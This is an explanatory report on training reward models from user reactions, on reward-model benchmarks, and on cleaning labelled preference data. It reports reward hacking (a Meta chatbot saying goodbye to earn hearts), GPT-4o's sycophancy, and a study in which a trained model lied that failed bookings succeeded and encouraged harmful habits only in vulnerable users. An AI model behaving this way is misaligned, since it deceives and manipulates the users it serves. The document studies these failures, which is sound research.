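A reaction is a yes or no on a single response, so developers can train on it with binary cross-entropy. The reward model then has to rank responses to the same prompt without having seen any comparisons. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested whether this works in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They took Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, kept one response from each at random, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This was an easier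 test than real use, because the raters had seen both responses before choosing.

### Responses without a reaction

Most responses get no reaction, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against counting that silence as a negative label. The evidence comes from BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Meta released in 2022. Users gave a thumbs-up to roughly 2% of its messages and a thumbs-down to another 2%, with a reason for each thumbs-down. Three crowdworkers then judged each message in a sample as good or bad, and the majority vote set the label.

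| User's reaction | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers considered more than four in five of the messages that received no reaction good, so a developer who labelled all of these messages bad would usually be wrong by their standard. A thumbs-up is only slightly better evidence of quality than no reaction, while a thumbs-down is a much stronger signal. Even so, crowdworkers considered about 49% of the disliked messages good, after weighting the four reasons for dislikes by how often users gave them. Some of those users may have been careless or hostile, but the crowdworkers may also have missed what the users wanted.

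A response that got no reaction can still be labeled 0 if the model's task is to predict whether a response will get a reaction, such as a heart, since that label is accurate. But it is a mistake to treat the predicted chance of a heart as a measure of quality.

### Which users react, and when

People react to some kinds of conversation far more than others. Suppose that 90% of users are satisfied with a chatbot's answers about spreadsheets and 60% with its replies about break-ups. If one in 1,000 satisfied users leaves a heart on a spreadsheet answer and one in 100 leaves one on a break-up reply, then 0.6% of the break-up replies get hearts, more than six times the 0.09% for spreadsheet answers, even though they satisfy fewer users.

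*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's language model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict reactions by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the response. A model that does this has learned little about which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

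Nie and colleagues observed that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. Their reward models therefore learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns, because a user who is already pleased is more likely to react well to whatever comes next.

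### Meta's Love reactions

The fullest public account of training on reactions is Han and colleagues' study of the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can hold a finger on a response and select a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The team chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to return to the app. Users whose ratio of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like the app are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

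The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Hearts were rare, so the team raised the share of examples with one to 10%. In a test on 5,000 later conversations, a random response with a heart had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random response without one (an AUC of 0.85). Some of that success may come from recognising the topic, since the two responses usually belong to different conversations.

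The model was very good at predicting how users as a group would react. The team averaged its scores on 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten chatbot versions, none trained directly to earn Love reactions. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when Meta tested the versions on real users. A developer could therefore estimate before a release whether a new version would receive more Love reactions.

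Next, the team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with three reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on expert annotators' choices, another scored safety, and the third predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three policies. In a live trial, each policy answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

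| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts, so the gains are roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The larger gain is much clearer, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

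Han and colleagues report the declines in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The differences in scores are more informative. Under the helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 means that a response from the policy with the highest weight on hearts has a 44% chance of being preferred to the original policy's. For the gap of 0.07, the chance is 48%.

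After training, the reward model was still roughly right about hearts, since the average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, fairly close to the live gains. The method failed because hearts had become a worse guide to helpfulness.

Training mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Its responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the team considered it useful mainly for tone and style. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since few people leave a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering the training data hardly reduced this problem, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

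### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often left a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The farewell probably did little to earn the heart, because the user was already happy and about to leave. But the reward model gave farewells higher scores because they were correlated with hearts, and training on those scores made the policy say goodbye more often.

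One user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Han and colleagues saw such repeated farewells only in the policy with the highest weight on hearts. They describe the middle policy as free of visible reward hacking, which seems generous, because its use of "bye" had nearly tripled and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

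The team suggests rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye would then earn a reward at the natural end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting. The team did not test this.

### Correcting a predicted chance for upsampling

Raising the share of rare examples in the training data is called upsampling. It gives the reward model more hearts to learn from, but it also inflates the predicted chance of a heart. In real traffic, one message gets a heart for every 999 that do not. In Meta's training data, the ratio was one to nine, so the odds were 111 times as high. Dividing the predicted odds by 111 reverses the change:

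real odds = predicted odds / 111

A predicted 50% chance of a heart means odds of 1 to 1. The correction reduces these to 1 to 111, so the response would get a heart about 0.9% of the time in real use. This is still nine times the average rate of 0.1%, which corresponds to a prediction of 10%.

The correction never changes the order of two responses, so best-of-n sampling works just as well without it. But it can change which of two chatbots has the higher average score. Suppose one chatbot's responses all have a predicted 50% chance of a heart, while the other's are split equally between 90% and 5%. The first chatbot has the higher average, at 50% compared with 47.5%. Correction lowers 50% to 0.9%, 90% to 7.5% and 5% to nearly 0%, so the second chatbot then has the higher average, at 3.8% compared with 0.9%. A developer who wants to forecast the number of hearts should correct each prediction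 before averaging.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving thumbs data is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

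In a longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

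OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Suppose, for example, that the primary reward scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 3 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest response wins by 0.6. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering one wins by 0.2, even though the primary reward has more than twice the weight. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, or results from training the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs.

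OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it, and each test missed the problem for a different reason:

- The offline tests generally gave good results, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to approve releases.
- In a live trial, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better.
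- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the live trial looks good.

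### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude suggest that users also approve of some conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search over 500,000 user-rated conversations for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or hand a personal decision to the AI. Examples include the AI confirming that someone is being persecuted or writing every message in a romance. Even the most common type of severe case occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

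Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the user appeared to have acted against their own values, since users can only mark a conversation down for a harm they have noticed, and these conversations often include expressions of regret.

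Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful response, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. As chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may also become rarer, which by itself would change the mix of rated conversations.

The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, sampled up to 32 responses to each and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The share of harmful responses changed little. Unlike the raw thumbs data, the reward model therefore did not favour harmful responses, but it did not select against them either.

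### Manipulation of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what a policy might learn from thumbs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. Other language models wrote the users' messages and feedback. The training method used the labels without a separate reward model.

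The team built four settings in which a harmful response could earn a better rating than a good one. In each, the model started out mostly well behaved and picked up the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training:

- Users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of it.
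- Users were unsure about trying something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their views, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

The most worrying result came when only some users were vulnerable. In the first setting, the team divided users into those who would reward encouragement of a harmful habit and those who would reward honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged only them. This gets more reward than treating everyone the same way, because the two groups approve of different responses.

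Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its response, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot user, however, reveals a lot about themselves in the conversation they rate.

The attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to stop it from encouraging harmful habits, even when this data made up 75% of the training set. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity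 often showed no change after training on user feedback, and they completely missed the model that targeted 2% of users.

The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour if users reward it, but not how often real users reward it. The team deliberately chose settings where bad responses earned good ratings, and acknowledges that the setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic. Simulated users can rate every conversation, while Meta's users left a heart on one message in 1,000, so a real developer would have far fewer examples of the vulnerable 2% to learn from.

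### Filtering out unreliable users

Some real users give misleading feedback on purpose. About 30% of the conversation partners in the BlenderBot 3 data were hostile or tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour. When building its successor, BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues filtered out unreliable users. They trained a reward model on part of the data and used it to predict the reactions in the rest, repeating this until every reaction had a prediction. If too many of a user's reactions disagreed with the predictions, they dropped all of that user's feedback.

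| Training labels | Accuracy on crowdworkers' unanimous labels |
|---|---|
| 94,428 user reactions | 80.7% |
| User reactions after filtering | 82.0% |
| 22,928 crowdworker labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered reactions | 89.2% |

Filtering helped a little. The crowdworker labels worked much better, even though there were only a quarter as many. However, crowdworkers also supplied the test labels, which gives their training labels an advantage. Adding user reactions to the crowdworker labels improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

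This kind of filter can remove pranksters and careless users, but it can't remove a bias that most users share. If most users gave flattery a thumbs-up, the reward model would predict a thumbs-up for flattery, and the filter would drop the users who objected to it.

User reactions were more useful when a reward model trained on them labelled all of the chatbot's messages, including those without a reaction. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot on the raw reactions and saw no substantial gain. With the reward model's labels, the share of new responses that the team's main reward model rated as good rose from 83.3% to 89.5%. The full-sized BlenderBot 3x also used the crowdworkers' labels and safety data. People rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

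### Engagement as a label

When reactions are scarce, a developer can use behaviour that every user shows, such as whether they reply. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this for Chai, an app for talking to AI friends and fictional characters. They used three alternative criteria for labelling a response as engaging: the user continued the conversation, the user did not ask for a new version of the response, or both. A small reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of four responses each time the chatbot replied.

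The choice of label determined what improved. The table shows changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model, with retention measured after 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three labels tested, predicting whether the user would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so a developer who looked only at conversation length would have chosen the worst label for keeping users.

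Engagement also depends on things other than the response. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to the same chatbot, conversations became 3% shorter. A user may stop replying because they are bored or because they got what they needed, but the continuation label marks the last response as a failure in both cases. Meta's hearts had the opposite bias, rewarding the chatbot for ending conversations.

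Chai also asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars, and 84.3% of those ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a response would get at least three stars made conversations 9.8% longer. One that predicted four stars made them only 1.2% longer, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding responses that users disliked therefore mattered more than finding those they rated highest. This fits the BlenderBot data, in which a thumbs-down was a much better indicator of quality than a thumbs-up.

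### The case for user signals, and their use in 2026

The main argument for user reactions is that they come from the people a chatbot is meant to serve. Han and colleagues point out that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of everyday users. User reactions also cover the requests people actually make, and they keep arriving as those requests change.

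Written replies may be more informative than clicks. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on feedback from real conversations, without preference pairs. These models outperformed 70-billion-parameter reward models on standard tests. The paper also notes that people typically object to answers that are long but wrong, which would help counter the length bias common in other labels.

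In an earlier study of similar data, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for implicit feedback, such as a user asking for clarification. They then trained models on the content of the feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative, which improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

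The team behind Meta's AI characters has stopped using user signals as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues tried to predict five signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user continued within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and continuing agreed well with the team's main reward model on which chatbot versions were better. But the team concluded that such predictions should not be optimised directly in reinforcement learning, because a policy can exploit their biases too easily. One reason it gives is that users tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and farewells are common.

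The team now uses those two predictions only as extra scores when choosing which sampled responses to train the policy on. The main reward comes from trained annotators, who compare responses by how engaging they are. Meta still judges each new version by how much real users engage with it, and seven of the eight versions it released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement. Using annotators' choices instead of users' clicks gives the team more control over the labels, but the goal is still engagement, which can rise without the answers becoming more accurate or useful.

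## Testing reward models and cleaning or mixing their data

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on labels held out of training. If those labels come from the same source as the training labels, they contain the same bias, so learning the bias raises the model's score. In the earlier example of tired raters who always choose the longer answer, a reward model that always picks the padded answer would score 58% on held-out labels, compared with 42% for one that always picks the better answer.

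A test can expose a reward model's bias only if its labels come from a source that doesn't share that bias. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) included a mock reward model that scores responses only by length. It matched 59.8% of people's choices between chatbot responses to hard prompts, slightly more than the 59.3% matched by NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model. On questions with checkable answers, the length-only model picked the correct response only 46% of the time, the lowest score in the comparison.

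### Four public benchmarks

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It covers chat, safety and reasoning, with one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt. Its prompts and responses come from existing tests of language models, and it reveals obvious failures such as scoring a wrong solution above a correct one.

RM-Bench uses the same prompts but varies the style of the responses separately from their content. The correct response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the wrong response is more elaborate in hard pairs. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will therefore do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

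Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. The first contains 16,038 choices by Chatbot Arena voters between responses from 20 models. The second has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses that a program has marked correct or incorrect. These are ordinary model responses, mistakes included, much like those a reward model is given during training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct response with three wrong ones in most of the benchmark, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. To test factuality, the team told some models to insert subtle errors, then kept only the responses on which two AI judges agreed about accuracy. To test instruction-following, the team added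 demands such as avoiding the letter "u" and checked the responses with a program. They checked the mathematics answers by hand. In one example, all three wrong responses describe a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° as obtuse.

Ties, another part of RewardBench 2, contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, but it should not score red much higher than green.

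The table shows scores that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published in *Skywork-Reward-V2* for their own reward models and earlier ones. Their best model led on all four benchmarks in mid-2025.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, hard | PPE, human choices | PPE, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, larger training set | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 79.8 | 87.2 |
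| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (v0.2) | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 63.6 | 61.9 |

All four models score between 94% and 98% on RewardBench, but they differ by more than 50 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the oldest model does worse than guessing. Even the leading model scored only 67.8% on the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2.

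Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the other benchmarks. They tested 17 reward models, three of which they had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Those three inflate the correlations because they fail every test. The Skywork team found that among 31 leading open models, raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve results elsewhere.

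### Whether benchmark scores predict results

RewardBench 2 scores predict well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The team used a fairly weak model to generate the responses because stronger ones were often right on most of their 16 attempts, so the reward model's choice would have made little difference.

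Training was less predictable. The team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open model that had so far learned only from example answers, with PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The last two columns below average different sets of tests, so they are not comparable.

| Reward model's starting point and labels | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
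| Tulu 3 8B, same two datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, one dataset | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, one dataset, trained for longer | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking responses but barely improved the policy. Reward models built from Tulu all raised the policy to about 60 if they had trained on similar prompts and scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, so even a modest mismatch between reward model and policy seems to matter. The evidence covers only one policy and three reward models built from Llama Instruct. The team recommends applying a leading reward model's training recipe to a model related to the policy, rather than downloading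 the leading reward model.

Frick and colleagues tested whether reward model benchmarks predict how people judge the policies trained with those reward models. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained one policy on each set by direct preference optimisation, and collected 12,190 human votes comparing the resulting policies. Four of the nine scored no higher than the original Llama model. One of those four was trained on pairs chosen by the first Skywork 27B reward model, whose successor scores 94.3% on RewardBench.

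A reward model's accuracy on individual human choices predicted the votes best, while its ability to rank whole chatbots barely predicted them. Results in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The team thinks this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Nine reward models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. When the team adjusted the votes with style control, accuracy on human choices became slightly less predictive, but accuracy on correctness did not.

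### A preference for the base model's writing

Reward models also slightly favour text from the language model they were built from. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them using reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Reward models built from Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than the other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Tulu. All the reward models ranked the same responses, so differences in response quality can't explain this.

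The preference persisted when the team compared only reward models with the same training data. The data also had an effect, as reward models trained on Tulu's preference pairs, which include Tulu's responses, favoured Tulu more. A benchmark with responses from only one family of models would give reward models from that family an advantage. RewardBench 2 uses 20 models partly for this reason.

### Comparing and cleaning datasets

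Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, propose three ways to compare preference datasets before choosing one: how much accuracy improves as the dataset grows, how much random label errors reduce accuracy, and how different the two responses in each pair are. They tested four public datasets on models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

How well a dataset fit the task mattered more than its size. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, whatever the sample size. The authors suggest that anyone who releases a dataset should report how much better a reward model performs when trained on the whole set than on 10% to 25% of it.

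When the team reversed 30% of the labels, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The models are less robust than these figures suggest, because a model that had learned nothing would still score 50%. If accuracy peaked at 65%, that would be 77% of the peak. Reversing labels at random also can't measure how well a dataset withstands bias.

For the third measure, Shen and colleagues convert each response in a pair into a vector and calculate how closely the two vectors align. HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

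The usual way to clean labels is to compare them with a second opinion, then remove or reverse those that disagree. This assumes that the second opinion is more accurate than the labels and has different biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a more targeted method. After it finds a bias in a reward model, GPT-4o adds the biased feature to rejected responses while changing little else, and a second GPT-4o call checks the result. This produced 528 to 811 usable pairs for each of three reward models. Further training on these pairs teaches the reward model that the feature doesn't make a response better.

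Developers disagree about whether to keep near-ties. NVIDIA dropped them from HelpSteer2-Preference. But Liu and colleagues' statistical survey shows that under the Bradley-Terry model, a label's information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one response wins. This product is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win, 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time and 0.01 at 99%. The information also grows with the difference between the responses' features, so a close comparison between two very different answers is more informative than one between near-copies. The formula assumes that the labels have no shared bias, but a judge's preference for length or formatting is most likely to decide the outcome when the responses are nearly equal in quality.

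Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, offer some support for keeping comparisons between closely matched responses. They selected the third of UltraFeedback in which the responses to a prompt were all good and similar in quality. With SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation, a Llama 3 8B policy trained on this third won 25.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 17.5% for one trained on the full dataset. With standard direct preference optimisation, the full dataset was slightly better, at 18.2% to 17.7%. These experiments trained policies, which benefit from good examples to imitate, whereas a reward model also has to recognise bad responses.

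### Careful selection or sheer volume

Skywork's first reward models are strong evidence for selecting training data. They were trained on about 80,000 pairs chosen from existing datasets and reached the top of RewardBench in 2024. Malik and colleagues later compared these pairs with 270,000 that GPT-4o had labelled for Tulu. Reward models built on Tulu 3 8B scored 66.7 on RewardBench 2 with the Skywork pairs and 63.5 with the Tulu pairs. The Skywork pairs gave much better results on safety and on recognising off-topic answers, but worse results on factuality (62.9 compared with 74.3). Training on both sets raised the overall score to 68.2, and the combination beat either set alone for every starting model on which the team tried all three options.

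For the second version, Liu and colleagues at Skywork gathered 40 million public pairs and cleaned them in two stages:

1. People labelled a small set under strict rules. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. In each of eight rounds, the team tested its reward model on the human labels and looked for new pairs like those it had got wrong. An error led to a search for eight similar pairs, while a correct choice made with 90% confidence led to only one.
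2. Reward models and language models then checked the remaining pairs without further human help. In total, 26 million pairs passed.

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set gave no improvement over training on that set alone. But about 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Scores kept rising as the team added more cleaned data.

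In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, human labellers who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Those who also had notes on what a good response needed added 1.1, and those with the full rules and tools added 3.2.

Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the final model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong rather than unusual. This also supports the simpler reading of WorldPM's filtered forum pairs. Skywork's results therefore suggest that selection matters more than volume, though its cleaning relied partly on reward models that could pass on their own biases. The high score on RM-Bench's hard pairs suggests that they did not pass on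 a preference for elaborate style.

### Sending hard cases to people

Developers can pool labels from several sources, as UltraRM's did, or train on them in sequence, as WorldPM's did with forum votes and then careful labels. They can also assign each source the labelling it does well. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. This is only roughly true, since human raters also share tastes that bias their labels, but it explains why a mixture might beat either source alone.

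One simple rule is to show a judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and send the other pairs to a person. If the verdicts differ on 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, the judge costs $600 and the human labels cost $1,340 at the 2023 prices given earlier. The total is $1,940, compared with $6,700 for having people label every pair.

The rule assumes that a consistent judge is usually right. But a judge that prefers the longer response in either order is consistent, so the rule would never send its mistakes to a person. Developers therefore need people to check a random sample of the cases where the judge is consistent too.

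Liu and colleagues at Skywork used human labels as examples to guide the judge on pairs similar to those their reward model got wrong. Choosing examples this way raised the average benchmark score by 0.9 points compared with using the judge's unaided labels.

The choice of annotator matters as well. In some methods that Liu and colleagues survey, each annotator has a reliability number that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a gap of 0.8, an annotator with a reliability of 2 picks the better response 83% of the time, while one with a reliability of 0.5 does so only 60% of the time. The hardest pairs can then go to the annotators most likely to get them right. Simple versions assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every subject, which is unlikely to be true of a programmer who also labels medical answers.

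### An audit of 1,000 labels

Suppose a judge has labelled 1,000 pairs and picked the longer response in 700 of them. The developer randomly draws 70 of those 700 pairs and 30 of the other 300, then asks people to label these 100 pairs without seeing the judge's choices.

| Judge's choice | Labels | Checked | Judge wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors in all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 700 | 70 | 21 | 30% | 210 |
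| Shorter response | 300 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 24 | 24% | 240 |

The judge is three times as likely to be wrong when it picks the longer response as when it picks the shorter one. If it had made the same number of errors at random, the two error rates would have been about 23% and 26%. The split therefore shows bias rather than noise, which the overall error rate of 24% can't show by itself.

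Subtracting the estimated 210 wrong choices of the longer response from 700 and adding the 30 wrong choices of the shorter one gives 520 pairs in which people would prefer the longer response. With only 100 checks, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 440 to 600, but it excludes 700.

The audit also shows where further checking would find the most errors for the money. Checking the other 630 pairs in which the judge picked the longer response would cost about $422 and should find 189 errors. Checking the remaining 270 pairs would cost $181 and should find only 27. Neither count includes errors that people share with the judge.

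### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

If the developer can't check more labels, replacing the 24 wrong ones helps very little, because the longer response still wins 682 times out of 1,000. A reward model whose only input was length would learn a score gap of 0.76 in favour of the longer response from the corrected labels, compared with 0.85 from the judge's original labels. The audit's estimate of 520 wins corresponds to a gap of only 0.08.

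Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this kind of correction into the training loss:

corrected loss = average loss on all AI labels − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the checked pairs

The second part estimates how far the judge's errors have shifted the loss, and subtracting it corrects for this. In the length example, this gives exactly the 0.08 gap. The method assumes that the human labels are right, that both sets of labels use the same kinds of prompts, and that the checked pairs cover the kinds of response the judge labelled. If the responses come from different models, the formula gives more weight to checked pairs that resemble the pairs the judge labelled.

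The team applied the correction to direct preference optimisation, using data in which 20% of the labels were trusted. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on the same data without the correction. Each figure is a win rate against a fixed set of responses.

| Task and evaluator | Plain mixture | Corrected | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
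| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction helped in every row, though the dialogue gains are within the margin of error. With only 5% trusted labels, the gain on summaries was 2.4 points according to Claude and 0.4 according to GPT-6 Luna.

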